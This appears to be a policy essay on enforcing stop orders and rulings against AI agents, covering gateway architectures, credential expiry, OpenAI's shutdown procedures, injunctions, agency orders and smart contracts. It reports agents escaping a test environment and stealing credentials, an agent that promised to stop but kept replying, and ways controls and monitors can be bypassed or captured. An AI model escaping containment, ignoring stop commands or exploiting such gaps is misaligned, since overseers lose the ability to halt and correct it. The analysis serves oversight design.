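Pause and defer differ in what happens when a deadline is missed. In Tallam's definition, a pause can have a time limit, after which the agent resumes. If a company enforced the officer's ruling with a one-hour pause and nobody intervened, it would pay the supplier an hour later. Enforcing the ruling requires a pause with no time limit, which is also how the architecture represents a plain refusal.

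The design does not specify how a person should take part, and *Harnessing Embodied Agents* adds five authority modes for this. Under *approval-required*, a person confirms each action before it starts. Under *approval-on-escalation*, she confirms only the high-risk ones. Under *interrupt-enabled*, she can pause or stop the system at any time, and under *takeover-enabled*, she can control it directly. Under *review-only*, she inspects the system's actions after they happen.

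Only the two approval modes hold an action back when nobody is watching. Interruption and takeover require someone to notice the problem and react in time, which is feasible with a slow robot arm but much less feasible with software that makes several calls a second. But asking for approval every time is less safe than it appears, because people who receive too many requests with too little context start to approve them without reading. Tallam calls designing good escalation an open problem.

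#### What has been tested

Tallam tested only the core that makes decisions, with a simulated agent and simulated enforcement planes. In 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation, the program always correctly determined which powers the last agent held, and it rejected every attempt to pass on a power that the delegating agent lacked. Decisions took between 5 and 15 microseconds on average, which is good evidence that deciding whether to allow each call need not slow an agent down much. The tests don't show whether real networks, banks and databases would carry the decisions out. Tallam argues, but did not test, that the six primitives cover every intervention a company might need, and rollback in particular depends on outside systems that can reverse what they did. Tallam also concedes that existing agent software offers few places to attach such checks. All of it exposes the moment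 of the tool call, but few programs expose the moment when the agent forms its plan, so for now a gate at the tool call is mostly what a company can count on.

In 1,000 randomized simulation trials, the embodied-agent framework intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorized actions. According to the experiment's logs, no action skipped the checks, so the remaining 3.8 per cent seem to have passed checks that should have refused them. Even when every action must go through the checks, the checks still need the right rules to stop unauthorized ones.

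The framework also monitors actions while they run, and it detected 61.3 per cent of violations at that stage. This is weak evidence of how real monitors would perform, because the experimenters gave their simulated detectors sensitivities of 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent in equal shares. Those average 60 per cent, so the result mostly reflects the chosen settings. A more useful finding is that the framework did no better than simpler filters at blocking actions before they started. Its advantage came later, when conditions changed during a task.

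Outside checks also reduce how much work agents complete. Tallam cites CaMeL, a defence that tracks where an agent's data comes from and blocks flows that the user did not authorize. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as email and banking, agents completed 77 per cent of tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent without it. Losing one in twelve of the tasks it would otherwise complete is reasonable for an agent with access to a bank account, though perhaps not for one that sorts photographs.

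### How much gets through after the order

Cutting off a credential often doesn't take effect immediately, because many services check its signature and expiry time without asking the issuer whether it is still valid. If the company tells the issuer to stop renewing an agent's credential, the agent can keep using the one it has until it expires.

Suppose the agent makes two calls a second and its credential is valid for 15 minutes. If the order comes just after a renewal, the agent can make 2 × 60 × 15 = 1,800 more calls. If the order comes at a random moment, the average is 900. A one-minute credential reduces the maximum to 120 but must be renewed fifteen times as often. If each renewal takes 50 milliseconds, which is within the range Tallam gives for identity checks, renewing once a minute takes less than 0.1% of the agent's time.

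If a system checks every call against a current list of rulings, a new ruling fails to stop only the calls that have already passed the check. If two calls start every second and each takes three seconds, about six are in progress when the ruling arrives. The delay from checking depends on where the check happens. A local check that takes 15 microseconds adds a negligible delay. A 50-millisecond query to a remote server before each call would take up a tenth of every second at this pace, if the calls start one at a time.

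Delegation can lengthen the delay. If the purchasing agent starts a helper agent at minute 14 of its 15-minute credential and gives it a fresh 15-minute credential, the helper can work until minute 29, and it could start another helper before then. Tallam's architecture prevents this because no delegated power may last longer than the power it came from, so the helper would get only one minute.

In the same architecture, withdrawing a party's powers does not automatically withdraw those it has already delegated, which could surprise anyone trying to enforce a ruling. By design, the architecture checks a delegation against the powers the delegating party held at the time and ignores later changes. If the company strips the purchasing agent of its right to pay, a helper that received this right five minutes earlier keeps it until it expires. To stop the helper too, the company has to enter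 the ruling as a new policy or narrow the helper's powers directly.

All this concerns the time after someone gives the order. The full delay also includes noticing the problem and deciding what to do, which can take far longer.

### OpenAI's half-hour rule

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI told US Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui that it was building automated shutdown capabilities. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an automated alert currently pages researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’* adds that the 30-minute rule applies to particularly severe alerts. OpenAI says it aims to build a monitoring system with graded responses, the strongest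 of which would shut activity down without waiting for a person.

The rule sensibly requires engineers to pause the activity if they are still unsure after half an hour. But the activity continues while they investigate. An agent that makes two calls a second makes 3,600 in that time, and it can make up to 1,800 more if the pause relies on a 15-minute credential expiring. Seven hundred agents at the same rate would make about 2.5 million calls in the half-hour alone.

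Whether to pause a system at once or wait for engineers to investigate an alert depends on how often alerts are real and on what each mistake costs. Suppose that a needless pause wastes $2,000 of computing time, that a real incident does $1,000 of damage a minute, and that engineers always need half an hour to tell whether an alert is real. If an alert is real with probability *p*, waiting costs *p* × $30,000 on average and pausing at once costs (1 − *p*) × $2,000. Pausing at once is cheaper when *p* is above 1/16. If the engineers need only ten minutes, the threshold rises to 1/6, so a faster investigation makes it more reasonable to wait. If they need half an hour but the damage is $10,000 a minute, the threshold falls to about 1/150.

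Which side of the threshold a company falls on depends on the quality of its monitor. Suppose the company runs 100,000 tasks a day, five of which go badly wrong, and the monitor catches all five but also flags one harmless task in 1,000. That makes about 105 alerts, of which 1 in 21 is real, and on the first set of figures waiting costs less. If the monitor's false alarms fall by half, 1 alert in 11 is real and the company should pause at once. Automatic shutdown therefore becomes easier to justify as false alarms become rarer or pausing costs less. The lower the cost of pausing, the stronger the case for having the monitor pause the activity automatically while engineers use the half-hour to decide whether it may resume. This would not suit every task, since some are dangerous to suspend halfway.

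The half-hour starts only when an alert goes off. In August, a letter published by Greg Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had failed to detect the July incident for several days. Whether engineers have 30 minutes or five matters little when detection takes that long. The letter also asked for the internal logs, which might show whether any alert fired and how people responded. OpenAI did not include them in its answer, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*, so lawmakers cannot judge how the alert system performed during the incident.

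An automatic shutdown also enforces a general judgement that someone made earlier, when choosing the threshold, rather than a specific ruling like the finance officer's. A monitor designed to detect hacking will not detect that the agent is about to pay for goods that never arrived, because the payment is normal except that she has forbidden it.

### When the agent gets past the barrier

Enforcement points are mostly software, and a capable agent may be able to break them. In July, according to Digital Trends, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. The barrier failed even though it did not depend on the models' preferences. An operator who places a control outside the agent therefore also has to keep the agent from gaining control of it.

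The usual answer is to put several controls on the same route. If the gateway fails to stop a forbidden payment one time in 20, and the bank's own block fails one time in 20 independently of it, both fail one time in 400. Independence matters more than the number of controls, because two gateways that run the same flawed software are little better than one.

Tallam's single decision point is a weak spot because an attacker who took it over would control every decision, which Tallam accepts would be catastrophic. As a safeguard, Tallam proposes a log that the decision point cannot alter, so that anyone can rerun a past decision under the recorded policy and check whether the answer matches. This exposes a takeover only after it has happened. A company that fears a takeover would want the bank to keep its own limit on payments, even though this partly gives up the advantage of deciding everything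 in one place.

Agents can also acquire credentials that their operator never gave them. In his reply to OpenAI, Casar asked which of the credentials and data taken by the models they had retained, and where it all went. When a company revokes its own agent's credentials, any that the agent stole keep working. Only the organisation that issued them can cancel them, and it has to learn of the theft first.

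A possible target of an attack can act without any of this knowledge, as Hugging Face did, but it can only protect itself. The agents lost access to one company's systems but remained free to try another's until someone found out whose they were. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists infrastructure for identifying and authenticating agents among its research priorities, so that people can trace an agent's actions. Because an intruder will not volunteer its identity, such a scheme would help mainly if services also refused unidentified agents.

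### Substitute models and copied weights

A ruling that restricts a model may not stop the agent that uses it. If a provider cuts off a customer's access to one model, the customer can switch the orchestrating program to another, and the agent can continue with the same tools, credentials and unfinished tasks. When the US government acted against Anthropic's models in June, the company objected that other public models offered comparable capability. Anthropic was disputing whether the directive was justified, but the availability of other models also limits what such a ruling can achieve in practice. A ruling about what an agent does should therefore attach to the tools and accounts it uses, so that the gateway blocks the supplier's payment whichever model the agent is using.

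Cutting off access doesn't work once a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public, because anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues describe the release of weights as irreversible, and estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. On that estimate, within about a year of a stop order to the developer of a leading model, people could run a similar model that no developer can switch off.

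Outside enforcement can still partly work after a model's weights have been copied. A downloaded model needs chips to run on and a bank's cooperation to move money, so a cloud provider can close the account and the bank can refuse the payment. This gives an advantage to whoever controls what the agent acts on. Hardware off-switches appeal to some people because they would also reach a copy run in private. Someone could disable the chips by refusing to renew their licences, but this would work only on chips built with the switch.

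### When there is no single switch

Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with a red button, with AI agents, whose control is shared among many parties and whose activity may continue elsewhere after a stop at one point. In the small example of the purchasing agent, the company runs the orchestrating program, a vendor may host the gateway, another firm supplies the model, a third rents out the machines, and the bank holds the money. If the agent has started helpers on other services, even more parties are involved.

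How serious this is depends on whether the controls lie on one route or on several. The gateway and the bank's block can each stop the same payment, so having both makes the officer's ruling more secure. Each extra route makes the ruling less secure, because that route must be blocked too. If the agent could also pay by company card, by standing order, through a helper with its own account, and through a partner's purchasing system, the ruling would need a block on all five routes. If each block works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five work together only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵).

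This suggests that a company should limit the routes before it runs the agent, while it still controls them all. An agent with one payment method and no permission to start helpers has something close to a single off switch. It is also less useful, and people who install agents to save work tend to give them more access.

The Singapore document names interruptibility as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but does not settle how to achieve it. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including some from leading AI developers and government safety institutes. The document lists the ability to intervene while an agent is running as a priority for further research, and says that methods for systems of several agents are less mature. Bengio and colleagues conclude that responsibility is spread across developers, the companies that deploy agents, cloud providers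 and open-source projects, and that none of them alone can ensure that agents are safe.

Outside enforcement therefore works best for a company restraining its own agent through its own gateway, where the finance officer can block the payment on her own authority. The bank, the partner and the firm that rents out the machines could each help too, but they need a reason to. She can't order the bank to refuse the standing order or the partner to lock its purchasing system, and the firm that rents out the machines may not take instructions from her at all.

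## The view that a ruling binds through the people who control the system

The finance officer cannot order the bank to refuse a payment, but a judge can. The bank's managers risk fines or jail if they ignore the judge, so they will tell their staff to block the payment. On this view, every ruling on a machine works in much the same way. It obliges someone who can change what the machine does, and that person changes it.

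A court or agency can fine or jail the people who run a program, or take away their licence, but it can do none of this to the program itself. A legal order can therefore succeed where a technical barrier has failed. Perez describes how eBay tried to keep out a crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, run by a company called Bidder's Edge. eBay posted notices telling crawlers to stay away and blocked internet addresses, but the crawler kept getting in. In 2000 a court ordered Bidder's Edge to stop. The crawler could get round the blocks, but the people who ran it could switch it off, and the order gave them a reason to.

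The law has dealt with deceptive machines in the same way. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, and US courts imposed a $2.8 billion criminal penalty on the company and sentenced two employees to 40 and 84 months in prison. Perez points out that AI agents could break this pattern, because an agent may resist being stopped even though no person decided that it should. Punishing people then helps only if they can still bring the agent under control.

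### Perez's four questions

Perez divides the power to stop a system into four questions:

- What can people stop, at which point, how quickly, and with what side effects?
- Who may stop it, and against whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify stopping it?
- Whose knowledge counts when people make or contest that decision?

Good answers to the four questions make a stop possible, but someone still has to act. The questions are easy to answer for an escalator. The red button stops it, anyone may press the button, a person in trouble is evidence enough, and recognising the trouble takes no expertise. But when a man got caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he died ten days later.

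When the US government moved against Anthropic's two models in June 2026, the company clearly had the technical means to cut off access. The government relied on a demonstrated way of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The two sides disagreed about who should have the authority to stop the models, what evidence should be enough, and who should have the final say on their safety. Anthropic withdrew the models anyway and argued afterwards, which is how a binding ruling is supposed to work.

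Courts, agencies and private tribunals have different rules about authority and evidence, but none of them adds any technical ability to stop a machine. They can only use whatever ability the person they address already has.

### A court injunction

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Suppose the company's partner sues in a US federal court to block payment of the disputed $49,000 invoice and asks for a preliminary injunction, which would hold things as they are until the trial. The partner must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the order would do more good than harm to the two sides taken together, and that it serves the public interest. Perez notes that the Supreme Court has rejected a mere "possibility" of irreparable harm as too lenient a test. The partner could well fail, because courts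 usually assume that a later payment can repair a loss of money.

If the judge grants the order, the partner's lawyers deliver it to the company. Under the federal rules, the order also binds the company's officers and employees, and outsiders who know of it and act with the company. The finance officer blocks the payment at the gateway. If the money goes out anyway, the partner returns to court, proves the breach and asks the judge to hold the company in contempt. The judge can then fine the company for every day it fails to comply, or jail a responsible officer until the officer complies.

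The company could not excuse itself by saying that the agent made the payment and no employee wanted it to, because civil contempt in the United States does not require intent to disobey. Inability to comply is a defence, but courts generally reject it from people who caused their own inability. Contempt therefore puts pressure on people who have control, or who had it and gave it up to escape an order.

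An order also has to cover the conduct it is meant to prevent. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, and a court forbade it to enforce the halt. The department then replaced the halt with a second one that had the same effect. As Perez recounts, the trial judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed because the injunction covered only the halt it named. Apple took a similar approach when a court ordered it to let app developers link to outside payment pages. It allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them. The judge held Apple in contempt, and an appeals court upheld that finding. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a party can be in contempt for violating only the "spirit" of an injunction.

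If a judge forbids a company to pay one invoice, its AI agent might instead pay the supplier a deposit on the next order, without anyone at the company choosing the loophole or even noticing it. A judge can reduce this risk by forbidding any transfer of value to the supplier, as a well-written gateway rule would. But an overly broad order leaves people unsure what they may do, and courts are reluctant to punish them for guessing wrong.

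#### How fast and how far an injunction reaches

A judge can issue an emergency order within a day if the case is urgent, even against people whom nobody has identified yet. In *AMP v. Persons Unknown*, the English High Court did this to protect a woman whose intimate images someone had taken from her missing phone. Hugging Face could in principle have sought a similar order in July 2026 against whoever was running the agents that attacked it. But nobody at OpenAI would have known the order was meant for them until the company had traced the attack. Disputes over whether a company may shut out another's software can also last far longer than the emergency. LinkedIn and the data company hiQ fought for more than five years over whether LinkedIn could block hiQ's automated copying before settling the case.

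A court that cannot reach the source of a harm can sometimes reach a company that controls access to that source. In *Google Spain*, the European Union's highest court held that search engines must sometimes remove links from the results for a person's name, even if the linked page is lawful and stays online. Cloud providers and banks are in a similar position with AI agents. An order to one bank could stop payments from many agents at once, without a separate order to each agent's owner. The drawback is that a private company has to make many of the individual judgements, as Perez observes of search engines.

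Courts disagree about how far such orders should extend abroad. In *Equustek*, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that made Google remove search results worldwide, but in *Google v. CNIL*, the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal. A company with staff or assets in a country will usually obey that country's courts about servers elsewhere because it has something to lose, while an operator with nothing there can ignore them.

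### An agency order: the Boeing 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. A Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189 people. On 13 March, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, grounded the model.

The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) is a two-page order that barred everyone from flying the aircraft in US territory, and barred operators with a US certificate from flying it anywhere. Because the order restricted the people flying the aircraft, the FAA did not have to change anything inside it or know what was wrong with it, including that the flight software was part of the problem. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but could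 not take off again. Operators could apply for special permits to fly without passengers, for example to move an aircraft to a storage base.

The FAA needed no judge's approval, because a US statute lets its head issue immediately effective orders in an aviation safety emergency. The evidence was preliminary. New information from the wreckage and refined satellite data on the flight path showed similarities between the two crashes. The FAA wrote that these similarities justified investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". A possibility would not have been enough for a preliminary injunction, though the comparison is a little unfair to the courts. The cause was uncertain, but 346 people had died, so the harm from a shared cause would clearly be serious.

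The order took effect at once, but the FAA issued it only after China had grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European regulator had done the same on 12 March. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) called the order a retreat from the FAA's earlier strategy of reaffirming that the aircraft was safe. An emergency power lets an agency act quickly once it is convinced that it should, but does not help to convince it.

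The FAA (2019) notified foreign regulators a week later that the order covered only US-certificated operators and US territory. The grounding became worldwide because many regulators each used their own authority. Country-by-country enforcement works well for aircraft, which have to fly through some country's airspace and land at an airport. It would work less well for AI agents, since an operator can move an agent to a server in another country and keep serving the same customers.

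#### When a fine becomes a price

A small business that broke the order faced a fine of up to $13,333 per flight, and a pilot faced a fine of up to $1,466 or the loss of her licence. An airline risked losing its operating certificate. The FAA could also ask a federal court to enforce the order.

The fines alone might not have stopped everyone. A small charter firm that made a $20,000 profit on a flight would still have been $6,667 ahead after paying the maximum fine. A fixed penalty in an agent's score has the same weakness. Revoking the firm's certificate is a stronger deterrent because the firm loses all its future flights. A contempt fine that keeps growing until the offender complies is also stronger. Neither guarantees obedience, especially from a firm about to go bankrupt.

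Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The order stayed in force until November 2020, when the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) lifted it on condition that operators made the required corrections to each aircraft and trained their pilots.

The US directive to Anthropic in June 2026 was faster but much less open. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take down one of the models. The government did not publish the directive or state its legal basis, whereas the FAA had set out its evidence, the penalties and how to challenge the order. Agencies can move quickly without giving up those safeguards, at least where a statute already provides for emergencies.

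### An arbitral award

An arbitral tribunal gets its authority from the parties' agreement, so it can bind the company and its partner but not the bank, the firm that supplies the AI model or the firm that hosts the gateway. To get an interim freeze on the disputed payment under the 2006 version of the UNCITRAL Model Law, the partner generally has to show that without the freeze it would likely suffer harm that money could not adequately repair, that this harm outweighs the harm the freeze would do to the company, and that it has a reasonable possibility of winning. The tribunal later decides the dispute itself in an award.

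A tribunal cannot jail anyone or seize a bank account. If the company ignores the award, the partner has to ask a court with power over the company or its assets to enforce it. The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with more than 170 member states, requires courts in those states to enforce foreign awards unless one of a few exceptions applies, such as that the company had no fair chance to present its case or that enforcement would violate public policy. A mistake about whether the goods arrived is not one of the exceptions. Once a court has adopted the award, anyone who defies it faces that court's penalties.

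The treaty is less helpful for stopping a payment that is about to go out. It covers awards, and courts disagree about whether a tribunal's interim freeze counts as one. The 2006 Model Law provides for enforcing interim measures, but it applies only in places that have adopted it. Arbitration can also be too slow, since a full case commonly takes a year or more. Some arbitral institutions can appoint an emergency arbitrator within days, but the purchasing agent can pay in a second. Parties who expect to rely on arbitration should agree beforehand who will hold the money during a dispute.

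| | Court injunction | Agency order (737 MAX) | Arbitral award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | The parties, their staff, and outsiders who knowingly help them | Everyone operating the aircraft within the agency's reach | Only the parties to the arbitration agreement |
| What someone must show | For a US preliminary injunction, probable success and probable irreparable harm, among other things | An emergency, on the credible evidence available at the time | The winning side's case on the evidence; less for an interim freeze |
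| Speed | A day in an emergency, years for a final decision | Immediate once the agency decides | Days for an emergency arbitrator, often a year or more for an award |
| Reach abroad | Depends on what the addressee has to lose in the court's country | US operators anywhere, foreign operators only in US territory | Enforceable by courts in more than 170 states |
| Sanction | Fines or jail for contempt | Fines per flight, loss of certificate, court action | None until a court enforces it |

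### Orders to delete a model

Most orders forbid conduct, which may leave a company with a system it should never have built. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and in 2017 added a feature that recognised people's faces. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, the company switched face recognition on automatically for most users and gave them no way to turn it off. It also kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. An order to delete only the photos would have left Everalbum with the models it had trained on them.

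The FTC's final order of May 2021 therefore made Everalbum delete the models too. The order covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2021). The foundation thought this was the first FTC settlement to require the deletion of intellectual property built on such data. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse* contrasts it with earlier settlements that let companies keep what they had built, including one with Google and YouTube over children's data. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court tested the evidence. The order came more than four years after the feature launched, which is far too slow for an agent that is causing harm now.

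Compliance with a deletion order is hard to check because someone can copy a model's weights quickly, and further training can make a copy difficult to recognise. Perez explains that the FTC relied on a written statement from Everalbum, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the material. The FTC had no enforcement point to monitor, so the order depended on someone at the company being unwilling to lie.

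A ban on using a system is often easier to check than an order to delete it. The FTC obtained both in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had to delete its facial-recognition models and could not use facial recognition in its shops for five years. A hidden copy is of little use to a chain that cannot use it in front of customers and staff. But a ban restrains only the company it names, so if someone else has the copy, the FTC has to find them and bring a new case.

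### Programs that nobody can change

A *smart contract* is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. The program runs whenever someone sends it a valid request, and no single operator can switch off all the computers. Unless its developers gave someone the power to change it, a judge may have nobody to order to stop or alter it. Smart contracts are therefore a test of how much this view depends on someone being in control.

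#### A court order carried out with administrator keys

In February 2022 a hacker stole 120,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, from Wormhole, a service that moves assets between blockchains. Blockworks' *Wormhole Counter-exploit Forces Scrutiny of Multisigs in DeFi* puts the value at about $325 million. The hacker later deposited some of the proceeds through Oasis, an application that ran on smart contracts. Oasis's administrators shared control of those contracts through a *multisig*, which means several keyholders must approve a change.

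FXStreet's *Crypto assets tied to $320 million Wormhole hack retrieved by Oasis exploiting* (2023) reports that on 16 February 2023 security researchers showed Oasis that it could retrieve the assets. The High Court of England and Wales then ordered the company to "take all necessary steps" to do so, on 21 February according to CoinDesk (2023). Oasis added a third party to its keyholders, and that party replaced the code that controlled the deposit and took the assets out. Blockworks reports that the third party was believed to be the trading firm Jump Crypto. Reports of the amount differ; FXStreet gives $140 million.

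The court could enforce its order because Oasis was willing to obey it and able to change the program. The court did not need the hacker's name or password, or the cooperation of the people running the computers that keep the ledger. If Oasis had destroyed its administrator keys a month earlier, it could not have carried out the order.

It also helped the court that the assets stayed where they were for the five days between the researchers' message and the order. An agent making two calls a second would make 864,000 calls in that time.

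Oasis said its administrators had this access only to protect users' assets, and it called the weakness that allowed the retrieval a previously unknown vulnerability. But a thief who obtained enough of the keys might have emptied customers' accounts in the same way. People often put money into smart contracts to avoid trusting an administrator, and the retrieval showed Oasis's users that they had been trusting one.

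#### When there are no keys

Tornado Cash was a mixer, a service that pools many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily tell who paid whom. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it for allegedly helping criminals, including North Korean hackers, launder money. In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the court reasoned that the sanctions statute covers "property", and that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not property because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them.

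The people behind Tornado Cash had irrevocably given up control of the contracts. In *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, BCLP therefore expects the ruling to have limited reach, since its reasoning would probably not apply to the many groups that keep some control over the blockchain services they run.

*Van Loon* interprets the word "property" in one statute, so it does not establish that the law is powerless against such programs. A win for the Treasury would not have switched the contracts off either. Sanctions forbid people to deal with their target, so they would have kept law-abiding users away while the program kept running for everyone else. The law can still reach users, or the exchanges where they turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, but it cannot make anyone carry out an order such as "return these assets" when nobody has the means.

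#### Decisions that carry themselves out

Some blockchain systems, such as Kleros, have their own dispute procedure and can enforce decisions without an administrator's cooperation. The parties lock money in a smart contract that will follow a Kleros decision. If they have a dispute, Kleros draws jurors at random from people who have deposited tokens, and the jurors review the evidence and vote. The contract then pays the winner automatically.

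This is faster and more certain than taking an arbitral award to court, but it can only move what the parties locked in beforehand, and only in ways the contract provides for. If the company had put the $49,000 into such a contract, the jurors could have sent it to the supplier or back to the company, but they could not have made the supplier deliver the missing steel or stopped the purchasing agent from paying out of another account. Kleros also pays jurors who vote with the majority at the expense of those who don't, which gives them a reason to predict each other's votes. That usually favours careful judgement, but a juror who expects the others to decide wrongly earns more by voting with them.

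#### The EU rule on safe termination

EU law requires some smart contracts to be stoppable. Article 36 of the Data Act applies to smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal*, the article requires access controls, an archive of the transactions and code, a mechanism for safe termination or interruption, and consistency with the underlying agreement. It would not have covered Oasis or Tornado Cash, because neither carried out data-sharing agreements.

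The European Commission has proposed removing the article. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, supports the removal on the grounds that terms such as "robustness" have no clear definition and that a termination mechanism may be incompatible with blockchains whose records nobody can alter. The first objection is fair, but better definitions would resolve it. The second is less convincing, because a rule on safe termination is meant to prevent programs that cannot be stopped.

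Article 36 still stood in late October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed a negotiating position on the wider package. Talks with the European Parliament will begin only once its members have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

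#### What control someone has to keep

An order can be carried out only if someone under the power of the court or agency can still pause the system, change it or cut it off from something it needs. If several people share control, the order has to bind enough of them. For example, if a change needs three of five keys and the court has power over only two keyholders, the program will keep running even if the court jails both.

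The control also has to be precise enough to target only what the ruling covers, and the keyholders need records that let an outsider check what they did. If the keyholders need a week to gather approvals, they can retrieve assets that haven't moved but cannot stop an agent that makes payments in seconds.

### Liability without control

Critics of this view worry that the law will punish whoever is easiest to find. Perez cites the term "liability sponge", coined by Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang, for a person who takes the blame for an automated system without really controlling it. Suppose the company names its bookkeeper as the agent's supervisor. The agent makes two calls a second, too many for her to read, let alone judge. If a forbidden payment goes out, the company can point to her signature. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price warn that designers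 have an incentive to keep a person in such a role even if that person cannot intervene effectively. Ben Green, who reviewed 41 policies on human oversight, concluded that they make the use of algorithms look legitimate by relying on checks that people cannot perform.

The objection is strong against rules that only require a responsible human. It is weaker against contempt of court, where a genuine inability to comply is a defence. It would hardly have applied to the 737 MAX order, since an airline can always decide not to fly an aircraft.

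Defenders of the view reply that duties should follow control. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each site where someone can halt it. The vendor that hosts the gateway would then answer for whether the gateway works, the bank for its own block, and the finance officer for giving a clear order in time. The bookkeeper would answer for comparing the records, which she can do. In *Chilling autonomy*, Cihon argues that policymakers can already use liability, consumer protection and cybercrime laws to steer developers towards agents that people can oversee.

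The reply needs to include a duty that applies before release. If duties followed only the control that people have today, anyone could escape them by giving that control away, as the people behind Tornado Cash did when they made their contracts unchangeable. Developers who publish a model's weights also give up most of their power to stop it, often for good reasons such as letting others study and improve it. A duty before release would at least make them decide who could carry out a stop order later, while they can still arrange it.

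## Whether a human command should always outrank the system's own decision

A system under human control can still receive conflicting orders. The purchasing agent may be subject at the same time to a payment limit from its designers, a freeze from a tribunal and a manager's order to pay. A rule that humans come first doesn't resolve the conflict, because people issued all three. Designers have to rank the sources of commands before they know which will be right in a given case. They also have to decide whether the system's own decision should ever outrank a person's.

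### How control systems rank commands

The simplest arrangement is to rank the sources of commands in a fixed order, known as lexical priority. Each source can rule out actions, and the sources below it can choose only among those that remain. If *S* is the set of actions still open and *P* is the set that the next command permits, the controller replaces *S* with *S* ∩ *P*, the actions in both. If no action is in both, it keeps *S* unchanged and rejects the command. The gateway enforces this order, so the agent's scores cannot affect it.

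Suppose the agent has five options for the disputed invoice. It can pay $49,000 to the supplier's usual account, pay it to a new account named in an email, pay half, hold the payment, or hold it and ask for proof of delivery.

| Rank | Source | Command that morning | Options left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency stop | Nobody has pressed it | All five |
| 2 | Protective limits | No payments to accounts the bank has not verified | Usual account, half, hold, hold and ask |
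| 3 | External ruling | The tribunal freezes the invoice | Hold, hold and ask |
| 4 | Operator command | The manager orders payment in full | Hold, hold and ask (order rejected) |
| 5 | Agent's choice | Whichever remaining option scores highest | Hold and ask |

Protective limits rank above external rulings here so that a mistyped or forged order cannot empty the account. The drawback is that the company writes its own limits and could use them as an excuse to ignore a tribunal. Someone with enough authority should therefore be able to change a limit to comply with a genuine ruling, through a slower procedure than typing a command.

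ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires the stop to override all other functions and operations in every operating mode. But the stop must not impair other protective functions, such as a device that frees a trapped person. Perez notes that anyone can press an escalator's emergency stop button without cause, and that the sudden halt can injure riders. Giving everyone the button makes sense only where a needless stop usually does much less harm than failing to stop when necessary.

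#### Keeping an override in force

A *latch* keeps a stop in force after the person who pressed the button lets go. Let *L* be true while the stop is in force. At each step the controller computes

*L*(next) = stop OR (*L* AND NOT reset)

Once someone presses stop, the latch *L* stays true until someone resets it. Its rule is stop OR (*L* AND NOT reset), so if a stop and a reset arrive together, the stop takes precedence. If the rule were (stop OR *L*) AND NOT reset, a jammed reset button would disable the stop. ISO 13850 requires a latch of this kind, with a reset by hand that does not itself restart the machine.

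An agent's promise to stop does not guarantee that it will. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed AI agents in a live laboratory for two weeks. One agent, Ash, wrote more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but still replied whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to block messages or halt itself.

#### Switching to a simpler controller

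The *Simplex architecture* ranks a simple controller that engineers have verified above a complex one. The complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe.

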